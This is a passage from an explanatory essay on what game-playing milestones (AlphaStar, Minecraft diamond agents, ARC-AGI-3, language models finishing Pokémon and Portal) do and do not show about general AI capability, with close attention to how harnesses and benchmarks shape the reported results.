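DreamerV3 had neither prompts nor videos, and it is the best evidence of exploration among the three. Its rewards marked the items on the route to the diamond, but it had to find out how to obtain them. It couldn't do this by memorising a map. Scientific American reports that the researchers reset the game every 30 minutes so that the agent would learn general rules instead of getting used to one world.

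The evidence on AlphaStar is mixed. Its main agents improved against strategies that DeepMind had kept out of the league, so they had learned more than replies to particular opponents. But AlphaStar apparently stuck to failing plans in some online games, and an agent trained without human data stayed very weak. AlphaStar seems to have been much better at refining human strategies than at inventing its own.

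Researchers can learn more by watching what a system does than by looking only at its score. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff at ARC Prize, which runs the ARC reasoning tests, reviewed 160 replays of two language models playing unfamiliar puzzle games, along with the models' written reasoning. Both models scored below 1%, and a score that low doesn't distinguish a model that had no idea from one that nearly had the right idea. The replays showed where a model dropped a correct hypothesis and where it kept a wrong one. Often, a model worked out what a particular action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

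### Whether the skills carry over

AlphaStar was three separate agents, one per race, and on Battle.net they played only on maps from their training. So the evaluation does not show that they could handle a new StarCraft map, let alone a new game. AlphaStar would also have needed new software to play another game, because its input was lists of StarCraft II units and their properties.

The diamond agents faced a new world in every attempt, but their goal was always the same. The twelve items on the route to a diamond are about 3% of the 371 that Guss and colleagues counted in Minecraft, so an agent that has learned to get them may be unable to make others, such as a fence.

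Neither project tried to show that a trained agent could do other tasks, so the lack of such evidence is not a failure on their part. But without it, the results don't establish general capability, even if a reader accepts every earlier step of the argument.

### Height and breadth

AlphaStar's rating is strong evidence of how well it plays StarCraft II, but almost no evidence of how many other tasks it can do. Playing one game at a world-class level can be as narrow an achievement as collecting a diamond in Minecraft.

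Suppose one agent beats 99.8% of players at StarCraft but cannot play 99 other games, while a second agent beats half the players at all 100. If a game that an agent cannot play counts as zero, the first agent beats an average of about 1% of players per game and the second beats 50%. The first is the better choice for a StarCraft opponent, but the second is probably the better choice for a game that comes out next year.

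The average also depends on which games are in the set. High scores on a hundred games that all reward fast clicking would be weak evidence that an agent can plan. Adding tasks improves a test of breadth only if the new tasks require different abilities.

A target can also require some breadth within a single game. In October, AlphaStar played all three races on several maps, which made that result more general than the January one, but it was still a result about StarCraft II.

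### General methods and general agents

A *general method* is a training procedure that works on many tasks, though each agent it produces may do only one. A *general agent* is a single trained system that does many tasks, including some it was not trained for. Claims about one often sound like claims about the other.

*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), a history of game research at Google DeepMind, gives several examples of general methods. In 2015, DeepMind reported that its Deep Q-Network (DQN) had learned 49 Atari games from screen pixels, without game-specific engineering. AlphaZero later mastered chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm. In both cases, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

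| System | What one trained agent does | Where the same training procedure worked |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Plays one Atari game | 49 Atari games |
| AlphaZero | Plays one board game | Chess, shogi and Go |
| AlphaStar | Plays one race in StarCraft II | All three races |
| DreamerV3 | Does one task | More than 150 tasks |
| SIMA 2 | Follows instructions in many 3D games | One agent covers them all |

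Moufarek and Bolton conclude that this earlier work showed AI "could master any game given a clear objective and enough training". The evidence from AlphaStar doesn't support a claim that strong. Imitation, self-play and leagues could all be useful in other games, but DeepMind demonstrated this combination in only one. AlphaStar also relied on a large collection of human replays and on summaries of each player's strategy. To use the method on another game, a team would need similar records and would have to decide what to include in the summaries. AlphaZero is much better evidence of a general method because the same algorithm worked on three games.

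DreamerV3 is even better evidence of general capability. Reinforcement learning programs usually need an expert to adjust their settings for each new kind of task. Hafner and colleagues kept DreamerV3's settings fixed across eight groups of tasks, including Atari games, mazes, robot control and Minecraft. They report that it outperformed other researchers' programs, which were often designed and tuned for just one group. In Scientific American, Keyon Vafa, a computer scientist at Harvard, called training one algorithm across such varied tasks "a notoriously hard problem".

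Part of the difficulty is that rewards come in very different sizes. A game may award thousands of points every minute, while the diamond task gives a single point for each of twelve items. Settings that suit one can ruin learning on the other. Hafner and colleagues dealt with this partly by having the networks predict a compressed version of large numbers:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

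A value of 1 becomes about 0.69 and a value of 1,000 becomes about 6.9, so the second is now ten times as large as the first instead of a thousand times.

They also rescaled the total reward that the agent tries to maximise. They divided it by *S*, roughly the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent totals, but only when *S* was greater than 1. This exception matters for tasks such as finding diamonds, where the agent rarely earns any reward and its estimates are mostly noise. Dividing by a tiny *S* would magnify that noise until it outweighed the agent's incentive to explore.

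These techniques make the training procedure general, but not the agents it produces. Hafner and colleagues trained new agents for each task, and the ones that find diamonds can't play Atari games.

SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, is an attempt at a general agent, built on the company's Gemini models. It sees the screen as a player does, takes instructions in ordinary language, and uses a keyboard and mouse. Moufarek and Bolton write that it achieves "human-like play" in games such as *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*. They do not give success rates or separate the games it had trained on from those new to it. This is the kind of system that would support a claim of breadth, but a reader would need that information to judge how far SIMA 2 has got.

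### How a claim about VPT shrank

A claim about one task can easily grow into a claim about a whole game. A forum writer wrote that VPT, OpenAI's video-trained Minecraft agent, had learned to play Minecraft as well as trained or expert humans. An organiser of BASALT, the sister contest to the diamond challenge, replied that this looked wildly false.

Contestants in that year's BASALT could start from VPT and train it further. The organiser argued that if VPT really played as well as people, it already had the abilities the contest's tasks required, so somebody should be almost certain to win the special award for outstanding performance. The organiser asked whether the writer believed this prediction.

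After reading more about the contest, the writer agreed that the original claim was largely false and narrowed it to diamond-crafting ability. The writer put the chance of someone winning the award that year at about 20%, rising to about 60% with another year of research and as much computing power as VPT's training had used. The organiser agreed that VPT was a clear advance.

OpenAI claimed less than the writer did. It described a human-level success rate at collecting the items that lead up to a diamond pickaxe, which is one route through the game. Even on that route, most of the agent's attempts ended without a diamond, though they lasted only ten minutes, and OpenAI notes that people take more than 20 minutes on average to make the pickaxe.

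The organiser also suspected that VPT had succeeded by memorising the most common human strategies, and that it was not especially good at planning or solving puzzles. The writer accepted that VPT did not come up with strategies on its own, but pointed out that people learn much of Minecraft from YouTube too.

That is a fair reply, but people can usually apply what they have learned to other tasks. A player who has watched a video about mining can also fence in some chickens. The organiser tested the claim well by asking what else VPT should be able to do if the claim were true.

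### More than one task in Minecraft

BASALT set four such tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a picture of it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in the style of the village. Software can check for a diamond but can't easily assess whether a house suits its surroundings, so the organisers had people watch pairs of attempts side by side and judge which was better. TrueSkill, a rating system related to Elo, turned these comparisons into scores. BASALT thus measured a level of performance on each task, although its tasks came from the same game as the diamond milestone.

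The contest tested more than skill at a single route, but it had only four tasks. Teams could also train a separate model for each task within the four days of computing the rules allowed, so a team with a general method could do well even if no single agent could do all four tasks.

*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collects 3,452 small Minecraft tasks, including fighting, building, crafting and trading. Each task is defined only by its goal, such as hunting a sheep. A language model, GPT-4o, then generates the starting conditions, including the weather, the surroundings and what the player is carrying. For example, the player might hunt the sheep with a diamond sword or only a wooden one. The researchers can also combine small tasks into longer ones.

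These variations help distinguish an ability from a memorised routine. If an agent can hunt sheep on a clear day but not in the rain, it has probably learned a narrower skill than hunting sheep. Zheng and colleagues found that leading agents did moderately well on simple versions and worse as conditions got harder. The agents were better at completing tasks than at being creative or recognising their own mistakes.

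GPT-4o also scored the attempts from video on six dimensions, including progress through the task. Its judgements agreed with human ratings 91.5% of the time. That is good enough to make testing on thousands of tasks practical, but the same model writes the tasks, sets the criteria and marks the results, so one error about the game could affect all three.

In MCU's "mine diamonds" task, an agent may start with an iron pickaxe and diamond ore nearby. This tests whether it can do the last step, while the contests' diamond task tests whether it can complete all the steps in sequence. A high score on thousands of short tasks does not guarantee success on one long one, so MCU complements the contests' task.

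### Chollet's argument about skill

All of these tests measure skill, whether at one task or at thousands. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, has argued since 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not the skill itself. Developers can raise a program's skill at a known task by giving it more practice or built-in knowledge. The final score doesn't show how much of either they supplied, or how the program would handle a task they hadn't prepared it for.

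Suppose two agents reach the same StarCraft rating, one after 200 years of play and the other after two. On Chollet's view, the second has shown more intelligence, provided that both started with the same knowledge. By this standard, DreamerV3 is arguably more impressive than VPT, even though it obtained diamonds far less often, because it had no human examples and less than a hundredth of VPT's practice in the game. The comparison is rough because the two systems used different controls.

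One objection is that nobody knows quite how to count experience. An adult who picks up a new game in an afternoon has spent decades learning about objects, space and other people's intentions. Chollet designed his tests to reduce this problem by avoiding language and specialist knowledge. They rely only on what he calls core knowledge, basic notions that nearly everyone shares. But a language model has been trained on more text than any person could read, and a test that counts only experience gained during the game leaves that out.

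Another objection is that a company that wants software to play StarCraft, or to do its accounts, needs skill at that job and may not care how efficiently the system learned it. This is true, but it doesn't show that skill at one game implies general capability. If developers built each skill separately, success at one is a weak reason to expect success at the next.

A test of unfamiliar tasks also becomes familiar once people prepare for it. The winners of the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier visual-puzzle test in the series, needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24%. That is much closer to gaining skill through extensive practice than to the quick learning Chollet wanted to measure.

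### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than the other tests to measuring the general capability that people hope a game victory shows. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan what to do. In the paper that introduced it, Chollet (2026) reported that humans could solve every game, while the best AI systems in March 2026 scored below 1%.

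By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model also learned efficiently by the test's measure, the number of actions used. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it was the median number of actions among players who completed that level, so players who got stuck did not lower the standard. Astra used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan ahead.

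This is far better evidence that a system can explore and adapt than AlphaStar's rating or the Minecraft diamond, because the games were designed to be unfamiliar. But the result depends heavily on the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it observations, tools, memory and hints. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%, but with the adapter it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

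The same pattern holds for newer models. The table combines the highest scores on ARC Prize's *Results* page with the standard-harness scores that ARC Prize published in September and that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December.

| Model | Score on the results page | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | 81.2% |
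| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | 49.8% |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks third in one column and first in the other. The standard-harness scores are still useful for judging which model is best, but the scores near 100% are no longer much help.

A harness can hide a model's ability as well as add to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture and finished a Pokémon game, yet it did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the model losing its earlier reasoning. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on. A low score on a broad test can therefore be as misleading about general capability as a high score on a narrow test.

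People can also engineer a system for this kind of test without training it on the test's games. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with one graphics processor and no internet access. Its agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single part. The software was tailored to games of this kind, though not to any particular one, and the score reflects the whole system, not just the language model.

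ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite goal. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees that the result is impressive but not proof, and thinks the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems on open-ended, real-world tasks. ARC Prize is now working on a test of whether systems can create new ideas, and Faisal reports that it hopes to launch the test in early 2027.

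### One dimension behind many benchmarks

The best argument for treating a single score as evidence of general capability comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It found that language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the tasks look unrelated. If so, a good result in one game might be strong evidence of a system's ability at other tasks.

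Its researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first such sum accounted for about half of the variation. All the main benchmarks had positive weights of similar size. Balrog, a benchmark made up of several games, had a weight of 0.27, close to the 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science questions.

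A second, much smaller component gave positive weight to computer-based office work and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced maths. It was called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. The component was only borderline significant, but Epoch AI reads it as a slight sign that developers get the capabilities they work on, since Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code.

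Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so improving it improves every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but only in the deep world should a model's scores on other tasks reliably predict how well it does on a task that nobody prepared it for.

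Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't seen in training and checking whether scores on it follow the general pattern. ARC-AGI-3 was a fair candidate when it came out. On ARC Prize's results page, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 83.9% and 81.7%, respectively, on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55%. Some of that gap may come from the harness, and two models are weak evidence, but the result looks more like the contingent world. Epoch AI also warns that tests that top models fail attract more attention than tests on which they do as expected, so striking exceptions are easy to collect.

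For a language model built to do many things, a good result in one game is some evidence about its other abilities. If every pair of benchmarks were equally correlated, a first principal component that captures half the variance would imply a correlation of about 0.5 between any two. One score would then account for about a quarter (0.5<sup>2</sup>) of the variation in another. A correlation of that size is useful for guessing which of two models is stronger overall, but too weak to predict whether a model can do a particular job.

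The correlation between benchmark scores doesn't apply to AlphaStar or the diamond agents, because Epoch AI included only models with scores on at least eight benchmarks, which rules out a program that plays one game. Its example of the contingent world is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. The correlation holds among systems whose developers were trying to make them good at everything. It could also mislead readers about a language model trained specifically for one game, because the model's score on that game would rise whether or not its other abilities had improved.

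## Language models that finish video games

AlphaStar and the diamond agents trained on the game they played. A language model such as Claude, Gemini or GPT trains on a wide range of text and images, and somebody then connects it to the game's controls through software called a harness. Since May 2025, language models have finished several commercial games this way. Finishing a game is a milestone, like obtaining a diamond, but one attempt can last for weeks, and the harness usually gives the model a lot of help.

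### How a language model plays

The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. The model writes some reasoning and names the buttons to press. The harness presses them in an emulator, a program that imitates a games console, and takes another screenshot.

Memory is the difficult part, because a playthrough takes thousands of turns and a model can process only a limited amount of text and images at once, known as its context window. The harness therefore has to replace old turns with a shorter record. Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes one of the simplest harnesses, about 800 lines of code for testing Claude Fable 5. On each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes. Every 20 turns, the harness prompted the model for a summary and deleted the rest of the history. The notes stayed until the model rewrote them.

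Notes can also do harm. In one of Hu's earlier runs, a small model wrote down that all movement directions failed. For more than 1,800 turns it acted on that note instead of the screen, and Hu abandoned the run.

The harness in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue did much more. According to Google's description, reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the harness read part of the game's memory and gave Gemini that information along with the screenshot. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini pointed out mistakes in the play. Two more copies, each with its own instructions, planned routes and solved boulder-pushing puzzles.

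### Why Pokémon became a milestone

In Pokémon Red and Blue, the player explores a region, catches creatures and trains them to fight. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders, then has to get through a cave called Victory Road and win a final series of battles.

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025) used Pokémon Red to show that the company's new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could keep working for a long time. Claude 3.0 Sonnet had failed to leave the house where the game begins, while 3.7 won three badges. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, then streamed the model's play live. He explains in Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* that he wanted to see how Claude handles work "over a very long period of time". Finishing the game was an obvious next target. Viewers knew the game and could follow every decision. Models from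 Google and OpenAI soon began playing too.

Badges serve as partial credit, much like the items on the way to a diamond, so runs that never finish can still be compared. But the badges are very unevenly spaced. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a forum post about the stream, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps in one building, Silph Co., after needing 29,000 for everything before it. The post also reports that it spent 112,000 steps in a later building, the Cinnabar Mansion. Opus 4.5 eventually had all eight badges but still had not finished the game.

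### The runs from 2025 to 2026

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 actions to earn three badges. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, another forum post, estimates that this took 140 hours, while an average person finishes the whole game in 26. On the public stream, Claude once spent 78 hours in a fairly simple cave. One commenter objected that the 26-hour figure comes from people who play a lot of games. As a child, the commenter got stuck in the first room, as Claude 3.0 Sonnet did, because the exit is a carpet that doesn't look like a door.

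The first finish came on 2 May 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), credits the project to Joel Zhang, an independent developer. The run took 813 hours, and Zhang kept changing the harness as problems came up. A second run, with a harness that stayed the same throughout, took half as long, but it also used a newer version of the model, so the harness may not explain all of the improvement.

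GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps that August, according to *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026). Later models finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer game. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that GPT-5.1 took 108 hours, about three times as long as a human player. Gemini 3 Pro took 17 days and 1.88 billion tokens, compared with a projected 69 days and over 15 billion tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*.

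Claude took another year to finish Pokémon Red, partly because its harness gave it less help. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* reports that Opus 4.5 was in Victory Road after 230,000 steps. Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps but stayed there for months. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed, a remake of Red. According to the caption of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision*, the model used only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game data. Hu points out that Anthropic published no code, step count, cost or number of attempts.

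In September 2026, an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play Portal, a first-person puzzle game. The model finished the game in 3,336 tool calls, or requests to the harness. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* gives the list price of the run as $571.18, or about 17 cents a call, though a $200 subscription covered it.

| Model | Game | Result | Steps | Time |
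|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Three badges, February 2025 | 35,000 | About 140 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Finished, May 2025 | 106,505 | 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Finished, started May 2025 | About 36,800 | 406.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | Red | Finished, August 2025 | 6,470 | |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Finished, late 2025 | 9,454 | 108 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Eight badges, early 2026 | 230,000 | |
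| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Finished, May 2026 | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Finished, June 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| GPT-6 Astra | Portal | Finished, September 2026 | 3,336 | About 24 hours |

A step is one decision by the model, and harnesses differ in how much a decision can do, so the steps column is not a reliable ranking. Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of button presses than Opus 4.6, and one regular viewer suspected that it pressed more buttons than 4.6 to get equally far.

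### How much the harness does

Zhang removed the screenshots during one part of Gemini's run on Blue, and the model played about as well without them. It had been relying on text that the harness extracted from the game's memory. The run is therefore poor evidence that Gemini could see what was on the screen. On the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang asks readers not to treat the run as a benchmark, because Claude and Gemini had different tools and information.

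Zhang also stepped in while the model was playing, though he said he gave no walkthroughs. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* quotes him on the one near-exception, when he told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. In about March 2026, Gemini finished Blue with much less help. It did not have the ready-made route planner and puzzle solver, although it could write its own programs to find paths.

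Portal required a different kind of help. Notebookcheck reports that the game froze while Astra was thinking, then ran in real time while it carried out its chosen moves. People argued over fractions of a second in AlphaStar's matches, but Astra had unlimited time to think. The result is evidence about solving puzzles and controlling movement, but provides little evidence about quick reactions.

In the more extreme Jev case, also from September 2026, a cheap decision model finished Pokémon Red while ordinary software read the game's memory, found paths and supplied goals. Without such help, the model reportedly could not leave the first town.

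Each kind of help removes a different problem. When the game's memory is available as data, the model doesn't have to recognise a door or a switch. A path-finder makes walking to the next gym one decision instead of hundreds of button presses. A list of goals means the model doesn't have to work out what the story requires next. These problems delayed Claude for months. Without them, the model only has to make a series of short choices, such as which attack to use and when to heal.

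Those choices still matter, since a team that keeps losing can't advance. But the failure without help shows that the software was necessary, not how much the model added. A tester could measure that by keeping the software and replacing the model with a simple rule, such as always using the strongest attack. If the rule also finished the game, finishing it would be almost no evidence of the model's ability.

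A better harness can save money as well as raise the score. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its "high" reasoning setting, cost about $41,000 to run on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and about $19,000 with the harness that preserves its reasoning between moves.

### What did the finished game measure?

Sceptics argue that the game and its published walkthroughs do much of the work. The game does help, because it allows almost unlimited retries. A player who loses a battle goes back to a healing centre and tries again. Suppose a game has *n* obstacles, and each try at obstacle *i* succeeds with probability $p_i$. A player who gets only one try at each finishes with a probability of all the $p_i$ multiplied together. A player who can keep trying will finish eventually, after an average of

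$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

tries. With twelve obstacles at 50% each, the player with one try finishes about once in 4,000 games, while the player with retries needs 24 tries. If one of the obstacles drops to 1%, the average rises to 122 tries, of which 100 go on that obstacle.

Two buildings took up about 162,000 of the 230,000 steps in Opus 4.5's run. When a few obstacles take up most of a run, a small improvement can turn months of failure into a finish. To get through Victory Road, for example, a player has to push boulders onto switches. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes Opus 4.6's long stay there to its inability to see the switches, which Opus 4.7 could see. The post does not consider 4.7 a big leap in intelligence.

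A regular viewer disagreed about the cause, saying that 4.6 often noticed the odd-looking tile and sometimes suggested it might be a switch, but usually dismissed it as decoration. It once wrote down what a switch looked like and later deleted the note. If so, poor reasoning and memory were as much of an obstacle as poor vision. The finish alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Still, retries alone are not enough. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* originally stated that random button presses had finished the game, then withdrew the claim because those runs had involved some human direction. Commenters argued that a truly random player would take absurdly long. The formula also assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but a model that keeps repeating one wrong idea may have no chance.

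Most of the evidence on walkthroughs comes from Hu. In July 2026, Hu had Fable 5 play a Chinese fan translation of Pokémon FireRed in real time, using only screenshots. The model won its first badge in 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. This supports Anthropic's claim that the model needs little help, though it covers only the first of eight badges.

Hu then read the model's reasoning. Its notes at turn 78 already included the next town to visit and an item to collect there, "Oak's Parcel", which the game did not mention until 141 turns later. Hu had instructed the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon games. A harness that keeps maps and walkthroughs out of the input still can't remove what the model learned in training.

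To see how the model would do without that knowledge, Hu ran the same harness on a fan-made game from January 2026 with no known walkthroughs. Hu, in *The Brave Wanderer*, compares the two runs after 2,000 turns each:

| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the main story completed | About 10% | About 1% |
| Time a person would need to get as far | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
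| Times the model wrote that it was "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |

The tenfold gap in the first row exaggerates the difference, because the fan-made game is much longer. Measured by the time a person would need, the model got about a third as far in the fan-made game as in FireRed. Missing walkthroughs may not explain all of that remaining gap. Hu acknowledges that the fan-made game's opening maze is harder than FireRed's first town, and the model played each game only once.

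*Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) reports that the model played Sapphire, another official game, even faster than FireRed. But in three attempts at Crystal, it never got past an early road. Hu attributes this to the model remembering Crystal only roughly. This is possible, but Hu proposed it after seeing the result, and Crystal is also an official game that has had published guides for decades. Hu plans a better test, in which the model plays FireRed with a rearranged map, so that what it remembers is misleading.

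These runs show persistence and recovery from errors unusually clearly, which is a reason to take them seriously. Opus 4.5 walked past an item it would later need to move boulders. More than 100,000 steps later, it realised what was missing, used its notes to find its way back and got the item. After losing a close final battle, Opus 4.7 bought healing items before trying again. In contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet once deleted its notes about a cave because it wrongly concluded that it had already got through the cave.

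Tests made of separate questions can't show how a model's mistakes build on each other, because a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. Karten and colleagues describe models that make a small error in a Pokémon battle and compound it, losing games they could still have won. They also saw models switch back and forth between goals or stick to a plan for too long.

Some of the persistence comes from the harness, which calls the model again after every failure. A person who spent weeks in one building would probably give up, but the model doesn't have that option. Recovering from a mistake is better evidence about the model, because the model has to detect that something has gone wrong and change what it does.

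It also seems to depend less on walkthroughs. In the fan-made game, Fable 5 lost a battle, wrote a plan for the rematch, trained its team and won. It updated its notes about as often as in FireRed and rarely got stuck in loops. But it walked past a healing centre and could not find it again five hours later. Both sides are therefore partly right. The model could keep working towards a goal and correct itself in a game it had never read about, but it had trouble finding its way, which its memory of the game had largely made up for in FireRed.

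### Separating the model from the harness

Karten and colleagues built the PokeAgent Challenge because runs that used different games, harnesses and ways of counting steps could not be compared. One of its two tracks is a race to the first badge in Pokémon Emerald. The organisers divide the route into 15 milestones and record time, actions, tokens and cost at each. They describe every harness by the information, tools, memory and feedback it provides, and by whether the model has had further training.

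They then ran several models in one harness, where any differences are more likely to come from the models, and one model in several harnesses, where any differences come from the harnesses.

With the organisers' harness, Gemini 3 Flash reached the badge in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average person took 1 hour 22 minutes. When the organisers ran leading models in coding harnesses such as Claude Code, the models lost track of how far they had got. Without any harness, they made almost no progress.

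That last result, from March 2026, is compatible with Fable 5's finish in June. "Vision-only" rules out maps and game data, but a run of that length needs some form of memory, and Hu's replication had notes and summaries. The milestone had changed from finishing with a lot of help to finishing with very little.

A shared harness may suit one model better than another, so each result measures how well a model plays with that harness. The organisers' harness helps with routes and battles, so a model that is already good at those would gain less from it. Testing every model in several harnesses would show whether the ranking holds, but a full game is expensive, which is partly why the race stops at the first badge.

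The project began as a contest at NeurIPS 2025, which showed that a language model can be useful without playing the game itself. The winning team, Heatz, used a language model to break the route into smaller goals and write a script for each. It then trained small neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved them with reinforcement learning. The team's agent took 40 minutes 13 seconds, less than half the time of the best entry in which a language model played directly. But it used 1,608 actions, while a slower entry, Deepest, needed only 649. The game ran in real time, so a model that took longer to choose an action lost time even if the action was better.

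### Against an opponent

Persistence helps much less in a competitive match, because a player can't undo a loss. The other track of the PokeAgent Challenge consists of two-player Pokémon battles, in which each side hides part of its team. The organisers score agents partly by GXE, the estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. When language models played only each other, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a GXE of 91% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 70%. In the contest, teams using reinforcement learning or search took all 16 places in the final tournaments. The organisers' strongest agents, also trained with reinforcement learning, could compete with top human players.

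These battles also test whether one benchmark score predicts the rest. Karten and colleagues compared 16 models' GXE with their scores on 49 other benchmarks. Two underlying factors explained 91% of the variation in those other scores but only 27% of the variation in GXE. A good score elsewhere was an unreliable guide to how well a model battled, though the paper overstates this when it calls battling "nearly orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to existing tests, since the correlation averaged 0.45 and reached 0.77.

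In StarCraft II, language models have mostly played against the game's built-in opponents. TextStarCraft II, which Weiyu Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, describes the match to a model in words and carries out its written commands. With periodic summaries of the game so far, their agents could beat the built-in opponent at its "Harder" setting. SC2Arena, from 2025, extended this kind of test to all three races and to more detailed commands.

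*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, from February 2026, added a model that predicts what the player will see after a proposed action. The agent suggests an action, checks the prediction and revises its choice. This raised its win rate by 30, 15 and 30 percentage points against the built-in "Hard", "Harder" and "Very Hard" opponents. The gains suggest that looking ahead helps, but wins over the game's own software cannot show how close a language model is to AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level against human players.

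## How to choose a target and read a reported milestone

In 2016, AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, asked machine-learning researchers when a program would be able to beat the best StarCraft II players. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster three years later, but whether that met the target depends on a few words in the question.

### The StarCraft forecast

The survey described a program that is given a video of the screen and beats the best human players at least half the time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the full wording, which hardly changed when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023.

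| Part of the target | What AlphaStar did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The best human players | Ranked above 99.8% of players, and reportedly won four of five informal games against Serral, the 2018 world champion | Not shown |
| At least half the games | Won 61 of 90 games online, against whichever opponents the matchmaking system chose | Not shown against the best |
| Given a video of the screen | Received lists of units and their properties | No |

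The last row decides the question regardless of how well AlphaStar played. The first row is a closer case. Fortune (2019) reported that AlphaStar could compete against the world's top players, but winning half its games against them is a higher standard, which requires a rating equal to theirs. By Battle.net's formula, AlphaStar's best agent would win only about 10% of its games against an opponent rated 7,000.

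The median researcher in 2016 gave the StarCraft task a 10% chance of becoming feasible within two years, 50% within five and 90% within ten. Levermore (2023) checked 32 of the survey's forecasts and judged that nobody had publicly achieved this task by February 2023. He first counted it as achieved but changed his verdict two days after publication, according to a note in the forum version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. AI Impacts had similarly judged in *Atari early* (2020) that StarCraft was close but not resolved as stated.

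The reversal made no difference to how accurate the researchers looked. Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average of

$$(p - o)^2$$

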